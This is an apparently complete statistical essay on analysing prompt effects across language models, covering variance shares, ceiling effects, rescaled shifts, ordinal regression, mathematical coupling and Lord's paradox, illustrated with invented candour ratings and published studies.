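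| What changed | Significant differences for Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|
| Deployment context | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

At the usual threshold, about 5% of such tests come out significant by chance, so the figure for temperature is no evidence of any effect. These figures count significant results rather than measure the size of effects, and they come from choices between pairs, not ratings on a scale. But they show that the same model can look steady or changeable depending on which prompts a study uses, even when no prompt assigns it an opinion.

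Compared with their own averages over the five conditions, all five models favoured countries in the Global South more when writing the video script, and countries in the Global North more in the neutral condition. Other shifts varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 33 significant differences out of 60, while Llama 3.1 8B had 15. In an analysis of variance, the shared shifts would count as a prompt effect and the rest as an interaction between prompt and model.

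In a second experiment, the models chose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 50, such as a death averted, a sum of money received or a nuclear war. The ranking of the outcomes hardly changed with the context, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. The correlation was this high partly because the list included outcomes as different as a nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease. A wide range of items raises a correlation, much as a wide range of personas raises the prompt's share of the variation. For only the outcomes about human lives, the average correlation was 0.88.

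Trhlik and colleagues also calculated "exchange rates", meaning how much of one outcome a model treats as worth one unit of another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Comparing the extremes of five noisy estimates exaggerates the difference, but rates in two contexts still typically differed by a factor of 1.55, which is a lot for anyone who wants to report one exchange rate as a fixed property of a model.

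### Do prompt effects carry over between models?

If a prompt affected every model in the same way, researchers could measure its effect once and apply the result to other models. Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, examined this with 153 psychology essays from three British universities. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked every essay under 27 prompts, which combined three features in three versions each:

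- the marking criteria, which could be absent, summarised or given in full;
- information about the usual distribution of marks, which could be absent, included, or included with a warning that language models tend to avoid extreme marks;
- the method, which could be to give a mark directly, to assess several aspects separately, or to choose a grade band and then a mark within it.

For each model and prompt, the researchers calculated the root-mean-square error, a measure of how far the model's marks typically fell from the human ones. They split the variation in this error among the three features, separately for each model. The criteria accounted for 57% of the variation in Gemini's error, and the method accounted for 35% in GPT's. In Claude's, the method accounted for 32% and the information about marks for 24%.

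Corsi and colleagues conclude that no prompt recipe works for all models. Their results suggest this, but less strongly than they appear to. The confidence intervals are very wide, at 29% to 78% for Gemini's criteria and 8% to 60% for GPT's method. A feature that is significant for one model and not for another may still have similar effects on both, and the researchers did not test the difference directly. They could do so by analysing all 81 combinations of model and prompt together, with an interaction between model and prompt.

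The percentages are also shares of three different totals. If the standard deviation of GPT's error across prompts were twice that of Gemini's, 35% of GPT's variance would be more than twice as large as 57% of Gemini's. To compare the models, a reader would need to know by how many marks each feature changed the error.

The researchers report gaps in marks, but these combine the effects of prompts and models. Across the three universities, the best and worst combinations of prompt and model differed in error by 3.8 to 5.1 marks, and at each university those two combinations used different models. At the first, for example, Gemini with full criteria had an error of 5.8 marks, while Claude with no criteria had an error of 10.9. Some of that gap may be due to the difference between Gemini and Claude.

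The study also gives an extreme example of how averaging changes variance shares. When the researchers analysed individual essay marks instead of one error figure per prompt, the three features together explained only 2.0% of the variation for Gemini, 1.2% for Claude and 0.4% for GPT. These shares are small because marks differ much more between good and bad essays than between prompts. But a prompt that lowers every mark by two or three points still matters to a university, and an analysis of the average error can reveal it.

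### What a variance share is good for

A variance share is most useful within the study that produced it. Researchers can use it to decide how to spend their budget, for example by using generalizability theory to compare the benefit of adding wordings with that of adding items. They can also use it to compare scales when the models, prompts and analysis are identical, as they were for originality and fluency.

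A study's estimate of the model's share of variation applies to everyday use only if the study's prompts resemble everyday prompts. Bućan and colleagues write that a model's default position captures less than 3% of the variation that matters in interactive deployment. That would be true if deployed system prompts were spread as widely across the political spectrum as the personas in their study. But few companies give a customer-service chatbot a hardline authoritarian persona, so the model's share would probably be much larger for ordinary business prompts.

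Prompts can have a large effect even when they account for a small share of the variation. They accounted for only 4% of the variation in fluency (the number of ideas), and Haase and colleagues call their effect on it negligible. Yet telling the models that they were supremely creative cut the average number of ideas from 58 to 20. The share is small because fluency differs greatly between models and, for some models, from one answer to the next. GPT-5.1's answers to the plain instruction had a standard deviation of 132 ideas.

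Researchers who publish variance shares should therefore also publish each model's default score and its shift under each prompt, in scale points. In the invented example, adding the "always agree" prompt changes all the shares, but the default scores still have a standard deviation of 1.73 and model C still moves 1.6 points under the candour prompt. Readers also need the full list of prompts and models, and need to know whether the analysis used single answers or averages.

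### Testing the same models with both kinds of prompt

Besides using different prompts, the two political audits used different questionnaires and tested different numbers of models, 26 in one and seven in the other. To find out whether the prompts alone explain the disagreement, a study would have to test the same models on the same questions with both harmless rewordings and opposed personas.

Debevc and colleagues tested each of their eight models without a persona and with five different ones. For every model, persona and level of numerical precision, they sampled 300 combinations of language, instruction wording, answer format and other details, including several wordings of each persona. The choice of language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the compass, which runs from −10 to 10. But they analysed each model and persona separately, so they don't report the model's share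 of the variation or the size of the interaction between model and persona. A joint analysis of their published data could estimate both, at least for the two families of open-weight models they tested.

Such a study must test the rewordings under every persona, not only under the reference prompt. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers in English, Spanish and French, with a neutral prompt and with five personas from Argentine politics. Qwen 2.5 showed no clear difference between languages with the neutral prompt, but did under four of the personas. Mistral Large showed clear differences with the neutral prompt and none under the personas. Sorting results into clear and unclear is a rough comparison, but these results suggest that a model's sensitivity to wording under one prompt poorly predicts its sensitivity under another.

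The full design need not require more answers than the existing audits. Bućan and colleagues ran each of their 13 conditions ten times with a single wording. Using five wordings and running each twice would take the same 63,700 answers. Researchers could then use the same data to calculate the model's share of the variation across the five neutral wordings and across the personas. If the share is around 90% across the wordings and a few per cent across the personas, the choice of prompts is enough to explain the disagreement. If it is small even across the neutral wordings, these seven models have similar defaults, and the difference between the audits must come partly from their models or questionnaires.

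## Whether a point on the scale means the same at the top and the bottom

Among the four invented models, Model C gained 1.6 points under the candour prompt. Model A could have gained at most 0.8, because it started at 6.2 on a scale that ends at 7. A ranking by shift may therefore partly reflect how far each model's score could rise.

This is a *ceiling effect*, in which differences shrink near the top of a bounded scale because scores can't go any higher. A *floor effect* is the same thing at the bottom. An average can hide either one. Model B's default score of 5.0 is below the top of the scale, but the model already scored 7 on the fifth item in the earlier table, so its score on that item couldn't rise.

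People who rank models by raw shifts assume that a point means the same everywhere on the scale. Others rescale the shifts first, and their ranking then depends on the rescaling method.

### Three measures of the same change

One way to allow for a high default score is to divide each shift by the room the model had. For a prompt that pushes scores up a scale ending at 7, the share of the room is

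$$g_m = \frac{\bar{Y}_{m1} - \bar{Y}_{m0}}{7 - \bar{Y}_{m0}}$$

where $\bar{Y}_{m0}$ is the model's default score and $\bar{Y}_{m1}$ its level under the intervention. Physics teachers call this Hake's *normalised gain*, after Richard Hake, who used it to compare courses whose students had started with different test scores.

The other common method converts scores to log-odds. The researcher maps the scale from 1 to 7 onto the range from 0 to 1, with $p = (\bar{Y} - 1)/6$, and then takes $\ln[p/(1-p)]$. The log-odds are 0 in the middle of the scale, fall without limit towards 1 and rise without limit towards 7. The *log-odds shift* is the log-odds under the intervention minus the default log-odds.

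| Model | Default score | Level under the candour prompt | Raw shift | Share of the room | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.2 | 6.7 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 1.07 |
| B | 5.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| C | 3.6 | 5.2 | 1.6 | 0.47 | 1.12 |
| D | 2.2 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.98 |

The models rank C, D, B, A by raw shift, but A, B, C, D by shift as a share of the available room, which is also their order by level. Their log-odds shifts are almost equal, so the models hardly differ in responsiveness on the log-odds scale.

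The measures rest on different assumptions about how much a point counts. When a change is measured as a share of the room left at the top of the scale, halving the distance to the top always counts the same, so a move from 3 to 5 equals a move from 6 to 6.5. Log-odds stretch both ends of the scale, so a move from 6.7 to 6.85 counts slightly more than a move from 4 to 5.

### Which differences survive a change of scale

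If the log-odds shifts had been exactly equal, the model-by-prompt interaction would have vanished on the log-odds scale, even though the answers were the same. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, explained when this can happen. In memory experiments, psychologists measured the probability of a correct answer but wanted to know how much information people had stored. Often they could assume only that more information led to more correct answers, not that equal increases in information produced equal increases in that probability. Candour ratings have the same problem. A more candid answer should get a higher rating, but nobody knows whether going from 6 to 7 takes as much extra candour as going from 3 to 4.

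Loftus asked which conclusions hold on every scale that keeps the scores in the same order. A ranking by level holds, and so does a *crossover* interaction, in which either the models' order differs between prompts or a prompt raises some models' scores and lowers others'. With only two prompts, some change of scale can remove any other interaction.

The invented scores contain no crossover, even with the "always agree" prompt included. The table shows one way to relabel all twelve scores without changing their order.

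| Model | Reference prompt | Candour prompt | "Always agree" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.2 becomes 3.1 | 6.7 becomes 4.1 | 3.0 becomes 0.5 |
| B | 5.0 becomes 2.0 | 6.0 becomes 3.0 | 2.0 becomes −0.6 |
| C | 3.6 becomes 1.1 | 5.2 becomes 2.1 | 1.5 becomes −1.5 |
| D | 2.2 becomes 0.0 | 3.4 becomes 1.0 | 1.2 becomes −2.6 |

On the new scale, the candour prompt raises every model's score by exactly 1.0 and the "always agree" prompt lowers every score by exactly 2.6. Other relabellings could put the four candour shifts in any order of size, because each shift covers a stretch of the scale that the others don't, such as A's move from 6.2 to 6.7. A relabelling can make that stretch any length.

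A crossover is different because it shows which model moved further, whatever a point on the scale is worth. Suppose D had reached 5.4 under the candour prompt and overtaken C, which reached 5.2. D would start below C and finish above it on every scale that preserves the order, so it would have moved further on all of them. In the human-rights study by Samway and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B must likewise have moved further than every model it overtook. The study of political sycophancy by Fu and colleagues contains the other kind of crossover, in which models move in opposite directions. Llama 3.3 70B moved towards users' stated opinions, and Kimi K2.5 moved away from them.

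Equal shifts can be just as misleading as unequal ones. If one model rises from 3 to 4 and another from 5 to 6, the shifts are equal on the original scale but not on most others. Loftus's rule allows an exception only when a prompt changes neither model's score, because both shifts are then zero on every scale.

With at least three models and three prompts, an interaction can resist every change of scale without any crossover. Loftus illustrates this with nine scores. Call the columns models *a*, *b* and *c*, and the rows prompts *p*, *q* and *r*. Model *b* under *r* scores higher than *c* under *q* (0.70 against 0.65), and *a* under *q* scores higher than *b* under *p* (0.45 against 0.35). If every score were a model part plus a prompt part, one could write

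$$b + r > c + q \quad\text{and}\quad a + q > b + p \quad\Rightarrow\quad a + r > c + p$$

because *b* and *q* cancel when the two inequalities are added. But *a* under *r* scores only 0.50 and *c* under *p* scores 0.55, so no relabelling can turn these scores into such sums. Psychologists call this test *double cancellation*. The invented models pass it, since the relabelled table consists of such sums.

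We can still make a few comparisons if we know something about the scale's shape. Suppose we know that the ratings compress differences in candour more and more towards the top. C started higher than D and its rating still moved more, so its candour must have changed more too. In each of the other five pairs, the model that started higher moved less, and compression could explain the smaller movement. If the scale also compresses differences at the bottom, even the comparison of C with D becomes uncertain.

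A point can mean different things at different parts of the scale, even when models score away from its ends. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) treats ceiling and floor effects as one symptom of this problem and borrows an example from Loftus about a 100-kilometre drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 kilometres per hour saves 30 minutes, while the same increase from 60 to 70 saves only about 14, even though none of these speeds is near a limit.

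Rohrer and Arslan add in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* that psychological theories often predict interactions without giving details, so researchers may not know how to test them properly. The claim that C is more responsive than A is similarly vague until someone specifies the scale.

### The steerability indices from IBM

In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (2024), Miehling, Desmond and colleagues at IBM Research wanted to find out whether prompts could make one model represent a wide range of values. They tested six small models, now outdated, and tried to compare them despite their different default scores.

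The researchers used 32 traits, such as agreeableness, narcissism and political liberalism, each with a set of statements that a person with or without the trait might make. They asked each model whether a statement was something it would say, and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". From the answers they estimated the probability that the model would show the trait, expressed as a distribution that they call the model's *base profile*. To steer a model, they listed one or more other statements in the system prompt as principles the model abides by, and measured its profile again.

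They also worked out the profile that a model would have if all its answers showed the trait, and the one it would have if none did. The *steering capacity* in each direction is the distance from the base profile to that extreme, so it measures the room on the scale. The distance is the *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance over which one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. With $k$ statements in favour of the trait, the steerability index is

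$$\gamma_k^+ = \frac{W(p, \hat{p}^+) - W(p_k^+, \hat{p}^+)}{W(\hat{p}^+, \hat{p}^-)}$$

where $p$ is the base profile, $p_k^+$ the steered profile, and $\hat{p}^+$ and $\hat{p}^-$ the two extremes. The downward index has the same form, with the lower extreme as the target.

Miehling and colleagues wanted such an index so that they could compare models uniformly even though their defaults differed greatly. They distinguish the effect of a model's starting point from its resistance to being moved even when it has room to move.

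The formula doesn't fully achieve this. When one distribution lies above another throughout, turning the lower into the higher only requires moving probability upwards, so the Wasserstein distance is the difference between their means. The upper extreme lies above the other profiles almost by construction, because it comes from answering every question in the trait's favour. Writing $\mu$ for the means gives

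$$\gamma_k^+ = \frac{(\hat{\mu}^+ - \mu_0) - (\hat{\mu}^+ - \mu_k)}{\hat{\mu}^+ - \hat{\mu}^-} = \frac{\mu_k - \mu_0}{\hat{\mu}^+ - \hat{\mu}^-}$$

The room cancels out of the numerator, so the index is the change in the mean divided by the whole range. It therefore ranks models in the same order as raw shifts do. For the invented models, where the range is 6, it would be 0.08 for A, 0.17 for B, 0.27 for C and 0.20 for D. A's index could not exceed 0.13, however well a prompt worked.

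Dividing by the whole range keeps the index between −1 and 1. Dividing by the steering capacity would have given the normalised gain, which can fall far below −1 when a model starts near the end of the scale. For example, Phi-3 Mini's default for openness was 0.974, which left it almost no room to rise, so even a small move in the wrong direction would have produced an enormous negative gain.

The table gives their results for a single steering statement. The first column of figures averages the defaults they report for the 32 traits.

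| Model | Average default, all traits | Upward index, average of four groups of traits | Upward index, personality traits | Downward index, personality traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Granite 7B Lab | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Granite 13B Chat | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
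| Phi-3 Medium | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.45 |

Miehling and colleagues conclude that the models tended to be easier to steer away from a trait than towards it. But the models also had much more room to move away. The highest default for any trait was 0.99, which seems to be the maximum, so Llama 3 8B could rise by about 0.24 on average and fall by about 0.74. Its average index was 0.22 upwards and 0.56 downwards. That is roughly nine tenths of the room upwards and three quarters of the room downwards, which reverses the conclusion for this model. The comparison is rough, because the average index covers only four groups of traits while the average default covers all 32, but it suggests that the difference in room explains much of the asymmetry.

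### Modelling the ratings themselves

The measures so far all start from averages, which discard information. A model that always scores 5 has a higher average than one that scores 7 on 60% of its answers and 1 on the rest. If a 7 is worth far more than a 5, the second model may still be better. Changing how much each rating is worth can therefore change even a ranking by level.

*Ordinal regression* avoids assigning values to the ratings in advance. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) explain the most common version, the *cumulative model*. It assumes that each rating comes from an unobserved continuous quantity, such as a judge's impression of how candid an answer is. Thresholds divide this quantity into ratings: below the first threshold the judge gives a 1, between the first and second a 2, and so on. A scale from 1 to 7 has six thresholds. For several models and one prompt intervention, the equation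 is

$$\ln\frac{P(Y \le k)}{P(Y > k)} = \tau_k - (a_m + b_m x)$$

Here $\tau_k$ is the threshold between ratings $k$ and $k+1$, and $x$ is 0 under the reference prompt and 1 under the intervention. Each model $m$ has a default position $a_m$ and a prompt effect $b_m$. The analyst sets $a_m$ to zero for one reference model and can add a term for each item. If all the $b_m$ are equal, model and prompt do not interact on the underlying scale.

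Suppose the thresholds are at −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and a prompt adds 1 to every model's underlying position. A model that starts at 0 goes from an average rating of 4.0 to 4.9. A model that starts at 3 goes only from 6.3 to 6.7, because it is already near the ceiling. The first shift in raw ratings is more than twice the second, but $b_m$ is 1 for both models.

The regression estimates the thresholds from the data, so the ratings needn't cover equal ranges. Bürkner and Vuorre analyse a survey in which 829 Americans said whether the government should fund stem-cell research. The three thresholds between the four answers were estimated at −1.25, −0.64 and 0.57 standard deviations. "Probably fund" therefore covered a range of opinion about twice as wide as "probably not fund", although coding the answers from 1 to 4 would have treated them as equal steps.

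Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, show that averaging such ratings as if they were measurements can lead researchers to find effects that don't exist, miss real ones, and even reverse the order of two groups. The same errors affect interactions, and averaging over several rating questions doesn't fix them. Liddell and Kruschke also surveyed articles in three leading psychology journals, and every one that analysed ordinal data treated it as metric.

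Unequal variation is one cause of these errors. Suppose two models are equally candid on average and both score near the top of the scale, but one varies more from answer to answer. Its most candid answers can't score above 7, while its least candid ones score far lower, so it gets the lower average. Likewise, a prompt that only made a model more consistent could appear to make it more candid.

Researchers have begun to use ordinal regression on ratings by language models. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it was to break a moral rule to benefit more people. Each model rated the dilemmas alone, then again after discussing them with one or two copies of itself. The intervention was a discussion rather than an added instruction, but the analysis is the same.

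All six models rated such actions as more acceptable after a discussion. The estimated effects, in log-odds, ranged from 0.57 for GPT-4.1 to 1.65 for Gemma 3, so discussion multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point by about 1.8 for GPT-4.1 and 5.2 for Gemma 3. If the two estimates are independent, the difference between them is more than four times its standard error, so chance probably doesn't explain it.

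It is harder to tell whether Gemma really changed its judgment more. Effects on an underlying scale are comparable only if the models share the same thresholds between scores. Here each model rated its own judgment, so a 6 from Gemma may not mean the same as a 6 from GPT-4.1. It is more reasonable to assume shared thresholds in studies where one outside judge rates every model, because the same judge's thresholds apply to all of them.

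The cumulative model also assumes that the prompt has the same effect at every threshold. But a candour prompt might turn many evasive answers into moderately candid ones without producing any more 7s. In the stem-cell survey, people with liberal religious beliefs differed from moderates mainly in choosing "definitely fund" over "probably fund". Bürkner and Vuorre show how to check for such uneven effects with a different ordinal model, and how to allow some groups to vary more than others.

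In this kind of regression, the amount of noise defines one unit on the underlying scale. The basic version also assumes that this amount is the same for every model and prompt. If an analyst fits a separate regression to each model, a noisier model has a larger unit, so the same change in candour produces a smaller $b_m$.

### When rescaling goes wrong

Rescaled shifts can be very imprecise for the models the rescaling was meant to help. Suppose each average has a standard error of 0.25, as in an earlier example. In the table, the number after each ± sign is the approximate standard error of that measure.

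| Model | Raw shift | Share of the room | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 ± 0.35 | 0.63 ± 0.33 | 1.07 ± 0.95 |
| B | 1.0 ± 0.35 | 0.50 ± 0.14 | 0.92 ± 0.35 |
| C | 1.6 ± 0.35 | 0.47 ± 0.08 | 1.12 ± 0.26 |
| D | 1.2 ± 0.35 | 0.25 ± 0.07 | 0.98 ± 0.31 |

A's share of the room is five times as uncertain as D's, because A has only 0.8 points of room and a small error in its default score changes that by a large proportion. With these errors, we couldn't be confident that A had used a larger share of its room than D, although the estimates are 0.63 and 0.25. Scores near the end of a scale usually vary less, which would reduce the uncertainty in A's share somewhat, but it would still be more uncertain than D's.

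Both measures can fail when a score is at the end of the scale. B's fifth item scored 7 under both prompts, so its share of the room is zero divided by zero, and the log-odds of a 7 are infinite. Analysts usually replace such a score with one just below the maximum, but the exact value is arbitrary and can largely determine the result. If A had averaged 7, replacing that score with 6.9 would give a log-odds shift of 2.2, while replacing it with 6.99 would give 4.5.

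The share of the room a model uses also depends on which way the prompt pushes its score. Under the "always agree" prompt, the four models fell towards 1. A used 0.62 of its room in that direction, B 0.75, C 0.81 and D 0.83, which reverses the order under the candour prompt. A therefore looks most responsive when a prompt pushes scores up and least responsive when one pushes them down. Even for a single model, a move and its reversal use different shares of the room. Going from 6.2 to 6.7 uses 63% of the room upwards, but going back from 6.7 to 6.2 uses only 9% of the room downwards.

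Log-odds treat the two directions alike, but for ratings, unlike proportions, the formula may not stretch the scale by the right amount at each point. Loftus's argument is a reason not to treat the near equality of the four log-odds shifts as evidence for that scale, even though a simple result seems more likely to be true. Any set of scores without a crossover under two prompts has some scale on which all the shifts are equal.

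Recent work still relies on raw differences and simple ratios. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 ways of steering two models, most of which change a model's internal activity instead of its prompt. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the target concept, and the researchers measured side effects as differences from the unsteered model. To see whether steering carried over to other languages, they divided the average gain in four languages by the gain in English, because the unsteered models' scores could also differ between languages. As with the other ratios, small errors can change the result greatly when the denominator is close to zero, which happens here if a method hardly works in English.

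### Tying scale points to outcomes

Establishing what a point is worth takes evidence from outside the test, such as what users do after reading answers with different ratings. It can't be calculated from the ratings alone. The table gives the percentages that two invented studies might find. In one, researchers record how many people drop a bad business plan after asking about it. In the other, they record how many people seek urgent help after describing dangerous symptoms.

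| Rating of the answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the bad plan | 4% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| Seek urgent help | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 5% | 20% | 90% |

If we interpolate between the columns for averages that aren't whole numbers, the candour prompt would lead another 27% of C's users to drop a bad plan, 15% of B's, 8% of D's and 2.5% of A's. For the medical question, it would lead another 35% of A's users to get help, 15% of B's, 7% of C's and 1% of D's. With the same ratings and prompt, A is therefore the least responsive model when measured by dropped plans and the most responsive when measured by users getting help. In a real study, researchers should convert each answer's rating before averaging, because the average rating can hide how many answers reached 7.

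Such studies are expensive, and an answer's rating might predict users' behaviour well for one model and badly for another. Some scales, such as one that marks each answer as sycophantic or not, need no conversion. The raw difference between two proportions on that scale is the share of conversations that the prompt improved, minus the share it made worse. A company that cares about the number of users affected should use that difference, even if a model with a low rate of sycophancy had little room to improve.

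An easier way to check for a suspected ceiling is to test the high-scoring models on harder questions. If model A gained about 1.6 points on questions where its default score was only 3.6, its small overall shift would probably be due to a lack of room at the top of the scale. The researchers would have to choose those questions using scores from separate runs, so that regression to the mean didn't inflate the gain.

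Even without this evidence, researchers can check which comparisons hold on several reasonable scales. Of the six pairs of invented models, only the pair C and D is in the same order on all three measures.

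## Whether models should be adjusted for where they started

Among the four invented models, those with higher default scores generally gained less from the candour prompt. The correlation between default score and shift is −0.75. Evasive models may be easier to make candid, or candid models may have had less room to rise on the scale. The correlation may instead come from the arithmetic. The shift is the prompted score minus the default score, so any error in the default score also enters the shift, with the opposite sign.

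We can't tell from four models which explanation is right. Even if default scores and shifts were unrelated, four models would give a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time. Testing more models would reduce the role of chance, but it wouldn't remove the effect of the subtraction.

### How noise creates a correlation

Suppose a few unlucky runs make a model's default score 0.3 points too low. Its shift, which is the prompted score minus the default score, will then be 0.3 points too high. Across many models, those with unluckily low default scores will seem to respond more to the prompt, even if the prompt moves every model by the same amount.

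Write $d$ for a model's true default score, $s$ for its true shift, and $e_0$ and $e_1$ for the errors in its two measured averages. The measured default score is $d + e_0$, and the measured shift is $s + e_1 - e_0$. If the errors are independent of each other and of the true values, the covariance of the two measurements across models is

$$\text{Cov}(d + e_0,\; s + e_1 - e_0) = \text{Cov}(d, s) - \text{Var}(e_0)$$

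The first term is the real relationship between default score and shift. If every model responds alike, this term is zero, but the second term still makes the covariance negative. Statisticians call this *mathematical coupling* because one of the two quantities is part of the other.

*Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues, 2013) shows that if two sets of measurements are unrelated and equally variable, the first set has a correlation of −0.71 with the change from first to second. Language models' scores would show this correlation if the models all had the same true default score and the same true shift, and differed only because of noise.

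In the four-model example, the covariance is −0.59. If each default score has a standard error of 0.25, noise contributes −0.06 on average, or about a tenth of the covariance. With a standard error of 0.5, noise contributes −0.25 on average. Errors that affect both prompts equally don't matter, because they cancel out of the shift.

*Regression to the mean* is a related effect that occurs when researchers select models by a noisy score. Suppose the true default scores have a variance of 3 and the noise has a variance of 1, so three quarters of the measured variance is real. Models that score 2 points below average would then have true scores that are, on average, only 1.5 points below. If researchers ran the same prompt again, these models' scores would rise by half a point on average. If they added a candour prompt for the second run, they would wrongly attribute that half point to the prompt.

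Medical researchers have made this mistake. In many trials of blood-pressure drugs, pressure fell most in patients who started with the highest readings, which suggested that the drugs worked better for them. Chiolero and colleagues report that this pattern disappeared under more suitable analyses.

### Removing the effect of noise

The simplest remedy is to measure the default score in two separate sets of runs, using one set to classify models as low or high and the other to calculate their shifts. An error in the classifying score then doesn't enter the shift, so the $\text{Var}(e_0)$ term disappears. A researcher with ten runs per prompt could use five default runs for each purpose, then swap the halves and average the results.

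Noise in the classifying score still biases the estimated slope (the change in shift for each extra point of default score) toward zero. Fresh runs also can't remove an error that every run shares. For example, if the wording of the reference prompt lowers one model's score, it will do so in both halves. Using different wordings for the two halves helps.

A researcher who knows how large the noise is can correct the slope directly. If $b$ is the measured slope and $k$ is the noise variance divided by the total variance of the default scores, a method from the statistician Nils Blomqvist gives

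$$b_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{b + k}{1 - k}$$

The measured slope for the four models is −0.20. The correction changes it to −0.18 if each default score has a standard error of 0.25, and to −0.12 if the standard error is 0.5. With a standard error of 1.0, the slope becomes +0.20, so the models with higher default scores would be more responsive. Chiolero and colleagues tested the method on simulated body measurements of 500 children and found it accurate when they had the right figure for the noise. Researchers who test language models can usually get that figure from repeated runs.

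P. D. Oldham proposed another approach in 1962, which is to correlate the shift with the average of the two levels instead of with the default score. If both levels are equally noisy, their errors no longer create a correlation. For the four models, Oldham's correlation is −0.68. The covariance behind it is

$$\text{Cov}\!\left(\bar{Y}_1 - \bar{Y}_0,\; \frac{\bar{Y}_0 + \bar{Y}_1}{2}\right) = \frac{\text{Var}(\bar{Y}_1) - \text{Var}(\bar{Y}_0)}{2}$$

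Oldham's method therefore tests whether the prompt brought the models closer together or pushed them apart. Here the standard deviation of their scores fell from 1.73 to 1.42, which makes the correlation negative. In *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022) prefer to report the ratio of the two variances, since it contains the same information and is easier to interpret.

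Oldham's method can also mislead. If models respond by different amounts, and those amounts are unrelated to their default scores, the scores will spread out under the intervention and Oldham's correlation will be positive. As Chiolero and colleagues point out, the correlation measures how change relates to the midpoint between the scores before and after the intervention, which isn't what most researchers want to know.

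A strong correlation can also be real without showing that low-scoring models are more responsive by nature. Goldsmith and colleagues studied recovery after a stroke, where patients with the worst movement tend to improve most. In one of their simulations, final scores were unrelated to starting scores but much less spread out. The change therefore did depend on the starting score, and not because of coupling. A prompt that specifies an exact degree of candour could have the same effect on language models' scores. If it brought every model to 6.0, the correlation between default score and shift would be −1, because the prompt had removed the differences between the models' scores.

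### Lord's paradox

Even without noise, researchers have to decide whether to compare models' shifts directly or to compare models that started from the same score. The two methods can disagree, as the psychometrician Frederic Lord showed in his famous note *A Paradox in the Interpretation of Group Comparisons* (1967). Lord imagined a university that wanted to know how its dining hall food affected students' weight, and whether the effect differed between the sexes. The university weighed the students in September and again in June.

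Two statisticians analysed the results. The first found that neither the boys' nor the girls' average weight had changed, and concluded that there was no sign of a difference between the sexes. The second used *analysis of covariance*, which compares final weights after adjusting for initial weights. He concluded that boys had gained significantly more than girls who started at the same weight.

An example with invented numbers shows how both could be right about the data. Suppose that boys average 86 kilograms and girls 74, in both September and June, and that students drift back towards the average for their sex, ending up half as far from it by June. A weight of 80 kilograms in September is light for a boy and heavy for a girl. By June, boys who started at that weight will average 83 kilograms and girls 77. These boys gain 3 kilograms and these girls lose 3, although the average for each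 sex hasn't changed.

Write $\Delta_0$ for the difference between the groups at the start, $\Delta_1$ for the difference at the end, and $b$ for the slope of final on initial scores within the groups. The two answers are

$$\text{difference in changes} = \Delta_1 - \Delta_0 \qquad\qquad \text{adjusted difference} = \Delta_1 - b\,\Delta_0$$

With these numbers, the first is 12 − 12 = 0 and the second is 12 − 0.5 × 12 = 6. The two are equal only if the groups start at the same level or the slope is 1.

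The same thing happens with models B and C in the earlier table of five items. C's average shift is 0.6 points larger than B's. But on items where the default rating was 4, both models gave ratings of 5 and 6 under the candour prompt, and on items where it was 5, both always gave 6. Analysis of covariance therefore gives an adjusted difference of zero.

The adjusted comparison uses different items for the two models. C's default ratings of 4 came from items 3 and 4, while B's came from items 1 and 2, on which both models were least candid. Matching the ratings therefore compares C's ordinary answers with B's most evasive ones, much as matching girls and boys by weight compares heavy girls with light boys. The plain comparison shows how far each model moved on the same items, while the adjusted one shows which model ended higher from a given starting rating.

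Statisticians still disagree about how to interpret the paradox. Lord thought that no procedure could reliably adjust for preexisting differences. Pearl (2016), in *Lord's Paradox Revisited*, argues that both statisticians were correct. The first estimated the total effect of sex on weight gain, and the second estimated the direct effect, which excludes any effect through initial weight.

Tennant, Tomova and colleagues (2023), in *Lord's 'paradox' explained*, reject this solution. They argue that both methods try to estimate the effect on the part of the change that the starting value didn't determine, and that their errors usually run in opposite directions. In their simulation, the two sexes differed by 12 kilograms at both weighings, and the correct answer was 6. Comparing changes gave 0. Adjusting for initial weight gave 6.0 with exact scales, 7.8 with a single noisy weighing, and 7.0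 with the average of two noisy weighings.

Noise can produce an adjusted difference even when nothing has changed. *Lord’s Paradox in a Continuous Setting and a Regression Artifact* simulates two groups of children whose abilities differ but stay constant between two tests. Comparing the groups at equal scores on the first test still makes them appear to change by different amounts.

The plain shifts are enough to describe how far B and C moved, so the dispute matters mainly for causal claims, such as the claim that C's training made it more responsive than B's training would have.

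### What random assignment can and can't do

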